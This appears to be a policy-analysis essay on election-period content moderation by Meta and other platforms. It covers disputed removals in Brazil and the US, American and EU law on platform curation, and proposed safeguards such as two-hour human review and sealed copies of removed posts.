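The Oversight Board's co-chairs said on 20 October that Meta's safeguards should have caught the mistake, and asked why the company had not fixed it sooner. They wanted election enforcement to be more transparent and consistent, and automated systems to account for language and political context. They also warned that too little moderation can damage an election, as can removing too much political speech. McSherry writes that perfect moderation at scale is impossible, but that powerful platforms still have to get reasonably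 close.

The coalition also asked Meta to promise that a person would review every automated decision about midterm material within an hour. That promise would cover far more people than Meta's two-hour promise in Brazil and would be much harder to keep. Meta made the No Kings page visible again within two hours, so the page would not have returned any sooner under the Brazilian time limit. The administrators might have regained access earlier if that limit had applied to ordinary accounts.

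### A Senate candidate in Florida

The third complaint came from a candidate for the US Senate in Florida. Wallace reports that Meta took down the candidate's page and then said its automated systems had done so by mistake. Much less is public about this case than about the other two. Meta admitted the error without saying what triggered the removal or whether similar pages belonging to rival candidates stayed up.

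Losing a page can hurt a candidate more than it hurts a protest coalition. Other groups can repeat a coalition's general message to vote early, but voters who want a candidate's own answer to an attack may look for it on the candidate's page. Well-known complainants can get a company's attention, but most of the people whom Meta's increasingly automated moderation restricts by mistake have no senators or reporters asking about their cases.

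### Error, biased design or deliberate favour

Three explanations could account for these incidents, and different ones may be right for different faults.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | The same fault affects other users, countries or parties, and its cause has nothing to do with the election | Reports on each incident, software changes and a full list of affected accounts |
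| Biased design | A rule that names neither side keeps restricting one side more under the same conditions | The rule, its thresholds and its error rates on comparable material from each side |
| Deliberate favour | Somebody orders different treatment, makes an exception for one side or knowingly leaves a helpful fault in place | Changes to filters and lists of protected accounts, messages to and from managers, and contacts with campaigns or governments |

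The number of faults that hurt Lula is weaker evidence against Meta than it first appears. Lula's supporters and the press reported problems with paid promotion, view counts, sharing, translation, image generation and finding Lula's profile through Instagram's search. If six independent faults were each equally likely to hurt either candidate, the chance of all six hurting Lula would be one in 64. But Lula's side compiled most of that list and had no reason to search for faults that hurt Bolsonaro. The faults may also have shared a cause, in which case they were not independent.

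The prosecutors' argument is similarly limited, because errors that differ by candidate are evidence against a random fault but do not show intent. A name filter that recognises "Lula" more easily than "Flávio" would produce a large, consistent difference even if nobody at Meta intended it.

Biased design is the most likely explanation for the image refusals on present evidence. The difference was far too large to be random, and Meta's stated policy suggests how it could have arisen. The filter's edit history would help show whether the bias was careless or deliberate. If Meta had listed both candidates' full names on the same day and overlooked the first name "Flávio", that would be evidence of a careless mistake. An entry for Lula alone, or a manager's decision to exempt Bolsonaro, would be evidence of deliberate favour.

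Technical error is a plausible explanation for the problems with paid promotion and view counts, because Meta says that both faults were global. Outsiders could test that claim by checking whether advertisers and video makers in other countries had the same problems at the same time. The internal messages that *Folha* reported make it especially important to establish when managers learned that Lula's campaign could not promote its posts. A repair within hours would suggest an ordinary breakdown, but if managers waited days while Bolsonaro's ads kept running, a fault that began by accident could have become a deliberate favour.

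The No Kings suspension also looks most like a technical error. A system that looks for abnormal bursts of activity is most likely to misfire on a campaign's busiest day, but deliberate sabotage would probably happen on the same day, so the timing does little to distinguish error from sabotage. A list of all the accounts that the same rule suspended on 17 October would be much better evidence. If it included shops, sports clubs and conservative groups with similar traffic, political targeting would be hard to believe. If equally busy pro-Trump accounts were not suspended, investigators would need to check whether Meta had put them on a list of protected accounts. The coalition asked about those lists in its letter.

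The design can do political harm even if the cause was innocent. A security rule that suspends accounts during sudden bursts of activity will most harm groups that mobilise people over a day or two, whatever their politics. The Trump administration's opponents organised the largest such event that October, so this mistake harmed them.

### The platform illiberalism reading

Iglesias Keller and colleagues see the Brazilian dispute as part of a larger pattern they call platform illiberalism. They argue that platforms once helped far-right politicians mostly as a side effect of rewarding outrage, but that some companies now openly use their ranking and moderation systems to strengthen right-wing movements.

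Their main example is X. They argue that Elon Musk redesigned its recommendations to boost his own posts and promoted politicians such as Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, while X removed material from journalists, rivals and critics. They think Meta has partly followed X's example. In January 2025 it relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, all but ended professional fact-checking on its platforms in the United States, and promised to work with Trump against foreign regulation of social media.

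Meta also stood to gain from a victory for Flávio Bolsonaro, who promised less regulation and whose party spends more on digital advertising. Lula wanted stricter rules for technology companies. Iglesias Keller and colleagues therefore have good reason to take seriously the possibility that Meta deliberately favoured Bolsonaro, but they write that any conclusion about whether and how it did so must wait for new revelations, research or a full investigation.

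Meta also had reasons not to interfere. Secretly helping Bolsonaro would have risked exposure by its own employees, some of whose messages did reach *Folha*. It would also have angered President Lula, who had a chance of winning and did win. Refusing to make images of Lula would have been a strange way to help Bolsonaro secretly, because anyone with WhatsApp could detect the difference in a minute. Altering the ranking of ordinary posts would have been a better way to help one side quietly, and neither public tests nor the published part of the court case can rule out that Meta did this.

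The thesis that Meta was using moderation to help the right would be easier to test with a clear account of which findings would count against it. It would lose much of its support if Meta's errors in several countries restricted right-wing campaigns as often as left-wing ones, allowing for how active each was. Errors that consistently favoured candidates who opposed regulation would make the case much stronger, even without a written order. Checking this would require enforcement records from many elections, and Meta has not released them even for this one.

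Iglesias Keller and colleagues also argue that the suspicion itself had political effects. Many Brazilians already assumed that American technology companies would side with Trump's allies, so reports of faults quickly became a campaign issue and helped to mobilise people against Bolsonaro. This could have happened even if every fault was an accident. Meta's late and vague answers to the court made the suspicion harder to dispel, and the public cannot check whether it was fair because the documents are sealed.

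## Legal and technical checks on suppression

Brazil's electoral court could order Meta to treat two presidential candidates equally. An American court probably could not, because the US Constitution protects a platform's choices about what to show much as it protects a newspaper's choices about what to print.

### Why American law protects curation

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. Trade associations representing companies including Facebook and YouTube challenged both laws. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) sets out how the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, applies to these laws.

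The Court's reasoning rests on older cases, which held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want to convey. The newspaper and the organisers were each assembling other people's speech into a product of their own, and forcing them to include unwanted material would have changed that product. The Court saw Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds the same way when the companies rank, label and remove posts under their own content rules. It did not matter that the platforms carry nearly everything users submit, because the parade organisers had also turned away very few groups.

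Texas said it wanted a better balance of viewpoints, but the Court replied that a state may not pursue its own idea of balance by making private speakers carry views they reject. American law therefore does little to limit a company's power to bury political material, and it protects much of that power from legislators. As long as the company is applying its own rules, it is protected whether it removes a forged tally sheet or a genuine one.

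The decision is narrower than this may suggest. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the justices did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' online behaviour has the same protection. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that the ruling mainly protects the enforcement of content guidelines. The Congressional Research Service points to an older case in which a state could require a shopping centre to admit students with pamphlets and petitions, so owners do not always have the right to refuse other people's speech.

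In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any person has made the kind of expressive choice that the First Amendment protects when a platform's owners leave an AI model to decide what counts as hateful. That question has become more pressing since Meta handed much of its content review to language models.

The justices also left open whether a state can make platforms explain each removal. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too heavy a burden, while another thought platforms could simply expand their existing complaints process. A duty to explain would make suppression harder to hide without dictating what a feed contains, so it probably has a better chance of surviving in court than a duty to carry particular posts.

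### Proving government pressure

Governments have much less freedom than companies to suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing speech the officials dislike, though such coercion is hard to prove.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2024 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order restraining the officials, the plaintiffs had to show that the officials had probably caused the restrictions on posts and would probably cause more. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden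 over government’s influence on social media content moderation*. The Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri* gives one of her reasons, which was that platforms had long used their own judgement in acting against posts they thought false. Justice Samuel Alito led the dissent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*.

Although the majority did not rule that the pressure was lawful, its test is very hard to meet for anyone whose post a platform has quietly demoted. A poll worker who doesn't know about the demotion will not sue, and one who suspects it must link it to a particular official using messages that only the company and the government hold.

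The Justice Department (2026) announced that the Trump administration had settled the same lawsuit in March 2026 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, the decree describes the government as having "unlawfully pressured, coerced, induced, and encouraged" platforms to censor posts about the pandemic, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. The decree's description is weak evidence of what happened, because there was no trial and both sides already agreed on the conclusion. Platforms also restricted the laptop story in October 2020, when Trump was president.

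Plaintiffs do better when officials pressure platforms openly. In April 2026 a court found that Pam Bondi, as attorney general, had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms take down speech, according to Techdirt. Meta and Apple had removed groups and apps that she objected to, and she had boasted about the removals on Fox News. Her boasts presumably made it easier to connect the removals to the government. An official who made the same request in a private call would leave plaintiffs much less evidence.

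### Holding companies to their own rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, argues that a platform deceives its users if it publishes one set of rules and applies another. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in August 2026, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026).

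The agency asked the public for complaints about platforms in February 2025 and received more than 3,000 comments. It has since investigated whether YouTube banned or demoted material that its policies had led users to think they could post. Insurance Journal reported that by the end of August 2026 the agency was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit, though it had not accused YouTube of wrongdoing and some of its career staff privately opposed suing.

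This approach could work against a secret demotion that broke a platform's published rules, but it is much weaker against suppression that the rules allow. For example, YouTube announced its ban on false claims about the 2020 election, so users could hardly say it had deceived them. A company that feared a lawsuit could also write vaguer rules. Zittrain observed in The New Republic that social networks and search engines already reserved the right to arrange their feeds and results however they liked.

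The FTC's settlements so far concern advertising. Havas became the last of the six biggest advertising agencies to accept an order over "brand safety" standards, which advertisers use to decide which sites to avoid. The FTC alleged that the agencies had agreed on common standards that cut off advertising money from disfavoured political views. A shared standard can make many companies drop the same outlet at once, much as a shared classifier can make many platforms remove the same post. The orders bind only the agencies and do not change how platforms moderate content.

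Critics see the FTC itself as a danger to free speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, says Ferguson is relabelling editorial decisions he dislikes as unfair business practices. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants Congress to narrow the agency's discretion so that nobody can use it to shape public debate. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sued the FTC for alleged retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). Koenig's *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (2026) reports that the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters made a similar complaint and won a promise that the agency would never repeat its demand for documents.

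Their worry has some merit. Both remaining FTC commissioners are Republicans, so a platform that wanted to avoid an FTC lawsuit might moderate Republican posts more leniently. The FTC would then have caused the political favouritism it says it wants to prevent.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how platforms make decisions. If a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules, it must tell the author what it did and why, whether software was involved, and how to object. Secretly demoting a post on those grounds, a form of shadow banning, is therefore unlawful in the EU, but platforms don't have to give notice of ordinary ranking, which applies no penalty. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken the Act by restricting a Dutch researcher's account without properly explaining why.

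Users have at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to software. They can then go to court or to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot impose its decision on the platform. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process did not let users properly explain their case or attach evidence. An appeal over footage of electoral wrongdoing could depend on whether the user can add a second photograph or name the polling station.

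The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and free expression. Breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 over Romania's presidential election. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok's recommendations, helped by networks of fake accounts, had made a once-marginal candidate far more visible.

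Outside firms check each year whether the largest platforms comply. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The firms used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents and interviewing managers, which show whether a control exists at the time of the audit. But a feed changes constantly, and a company's description of it can be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. The auditing firms may also depend financially on the platforms they examine.

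Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users. These would catch false explanations like TikTok's, but as the election audits showed, they would probably miss a demotion that lasted a few hours.

The European Media Freedom Act, whose platform rules took effect in August 2025, gives news organisations stronger protection. Before a very large platform restricts a recognised outlet's material for breaking its rules, it must give reasons and allow the outlet 24 hours to reply. The outlet must declare that it is editorially independent and subject to regulation or a recognised code of standards. Under a large exception, a platform need not wait when acting against illegal content or meeting its duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks, including risks to elections.

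### Whether these laws cause suppression

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that the Digital Services Act itself pushes companies to censor. Their strongest point is about financial incentives. Suppose a company expects to lose €1,000 in fines and legal costs for each false election post it leaves up, and €10 for each true one it removes. It saves money by removing any post with more than about a 1% chance of being false. If both mistakes cost the same, it would remove only posts that were more likely false than true.

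Defenders reply that the Act does not make false statements illegal, and that it requires platforms to weigh free expression and hear appeals. Without it, European users would have fewer ways to contest a removal. The database of European moderation decisions showed no meaningful surge around the 2024 European elections. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the records are too poor to rule out a smaller one.

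The reply is more convincing about the text of the Act than about how a cautious company will behave. Regulators can easily see a false post that millions of people shared, but they seldom hear about a true post that disappeared after 50 views. Leaving up false posts will therefore probably continue to cost companies more than removing true ones. Fining companies for failing to answer appeals on time would help reduce that difference.

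### Measures for the days around a vote

#### Human review against the clock

A platform could promise that a person will review any automated removal of election material within, say, two hours of an appeal. Ordinary appeals have no deadline in hours. Such reviews would mainly catch accidental errors. The main precedent, Meta's promise to Brazil's two presidential campaigns, covered only their advertising accounts.

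Extending that promise to everyone would require staff. Suppose software removes 30,000 election posts in a country over ten hours of voting, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 250 people the full ten hours. If only one author in ten appealed, 25 reviewers would be enough, although appeals would not arrive evenly and groups with many fake accounts could flood the queue. Local-language reviewers would be hardest to find in small countries.

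#### Sealed copies

A platform could also keep a copy of every election post it removes, along with the time of upload, the account and the reason for removal. It would then send an outside body a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A court could later check the copy against the hash to confirm that nobody had tampered with it since. The EU already requires platforms to preserve terrorist material for six months after removing it, partly in case the removal was a mistake.

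Sealed copies would preserve evidence for somebody who could correct the count, though they would not inform voters. But they could reveal witnesses' identities to the officials those witnesses accuse. Election authorities are sometimes the suspects, so no authority should be able to open a copy alone. The platform could encrypt each copy so that opening it would require agreement from any three of five keyholders, such as a court, the election authority, an observer group and the two largest parties.

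#### News and documentation

Many platforms already make exceptions for news and documentary material that would otherwise break their rules. YouTube's removal of the congressional committee's video shows that these exceptions work only if the software or reviewer applies them correctly. An exception based on who posted the material is easier to apply but excludes ordinary witnesses. One based on purpose would include them, but someone would have to judge whether a person posted a video to expose fraud or to make a false claim of fraud.

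#### Data for outsiders

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers and journalists track how public posts spread. It also declined to extend the partnership behind its 2020 election studies. *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2024) described how much outsiders could see of Meta's moderation that year, including its part in the 2024 election, as "near zero". The United States had no law requiring platforms to share such data.

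The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data. Researchers can request public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data too. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Applications for internal data take far too long to help during an election, but companies have more reason not to suppress a story if they know researchers may later see their logs. To detect suppression sooner, outsiders would need a tool like CrowdTangle that shows live figures on public posts.

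#### Choosing the ranking

The largest platforms in the EU must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Such a feed provides part of the baseline that Zittrain found missing from personalised feeds, but companies can make it hard for users to keep that feed selected. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop resetting users' choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case shortly before a national election.

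Few people may use the option anyway, since most participants in the X experiment had stayed with the default algorithmic feed.

#### A fiduciary duty

Zittrain's information fiduciaries would give up ideological ranking and automatically record when they shared users' personal data or used it in a new way. He compared the choice to finance, where investment advisers, unlike brokers, owe their clients loyalty, and customers can ask which they are dealing with. Because companies would volunteer, the duty avoids most of the constitutional problems that Texas faced.

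A voluntary duty is a weak check on motive, though, because it works best on companies that don't need it. Large platforms have not adopted it in the form he proposed. His data records would also have to cover ranking penalties, because demoting a tally sheet need not involve personal data and the records would otherwise miss it. The duty would be stronger if regulators could punish a company for breaking its promise, as the FTC says it can, but enforcement would again depend on who ran the regulator.

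#### The cost to legitimate moderation

Some of these measures would also make it harder to remove forgeries, threats and false voting instructions.

| Measure | Effect on legitimate moderation |
|---|---|
| Fast human review | Little, unless rushed reviewers restore forgeries or false appeals crowd out real ones |
| Sealed copies | Almost none, since the post stays down |
| News exemptions | Considerable, because propagandists can pose as news outlets and a false report may stay up for a crucial day |
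| Independent data access | Little, if live data leaves out the exact thresholds that people could use to evade detection |
| User-chosen ranking | Some, since Meta's chronological feed carried more material from untrustworthy sources |
| Fiduciary duty | Little, if the duty clearly allows removals for safety |
| A ban on moderating by viewpoint, as in Texas | Severe, because it could protect false fraud claims as political opinions |

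An exemption for news need not cover false polling dates, which are quick to check.

### One video on election day

Suppose voting runs from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. At 10 a.m. a voter films an official pushing a bundle of marked ballots into a box and posts the video. Two minutes later, a classifier removes it as false election information, and she appeals at 10:15.

Speed matters more here than with a tally sheet. Officials who hear about the video during the day can set the box aside, but once its ballots are mixed with others, nobody can pick out the fraudulent ones.

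| Route | When it could produce a result | Could it help before 8 p.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal to the platform | No fixed time | Perhaps |
| Human review within two hours | By 12:15 p.m. | Yes |
| Independent appeals body in the EU | Normally within 90 days | No |
| American lawsuit over government pressure | Months or years | No |
| FTC action against the platform | Probably years | No |
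| A recognised EU news outlet posts the video at 1 p.m. | The platform must normally wait until 1 p.m. the next day to restrict it | Yes, unless the platform relies on an exception |
| Keyholders open the sealed copy | Within hours, if enough of them are on duty | Yes, by alerting officials, though voters would not see the video |

The two-hour review is the only route with a fixed deadline that could restore the voter's own post before the polls close. If the reviewer may restore only verified claims, the appeal fails, because at noon nobody can be sure that the ballots in the video are fraudulent. If the rule is instead to restore the video with a label unless it shows signs of forgery, such as an earlier copy from another election, the video returns with almost eight hours of voting left. This second rule gets genuine evidence back in time, but it would also restore a convincing forgery.

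The platform would also have to remove the video's hash from its bank of banned images. Even then, the restored post might reach few people, because ranking depends heavily on early reactions and the post would have missed two hours of them. The platform could partly make up for this by treating the post as newly published.

The voter's best option would probably be to send the file to a newspaper and an election observer while her appeal was pending. But she would first have to know that the platform had removed the video. If the platform had demoted it instead, European law would entitle her to a notice, but in the United States she might see only a low view count. She would then have no reason to appeal, and the two-hour limit would never start.
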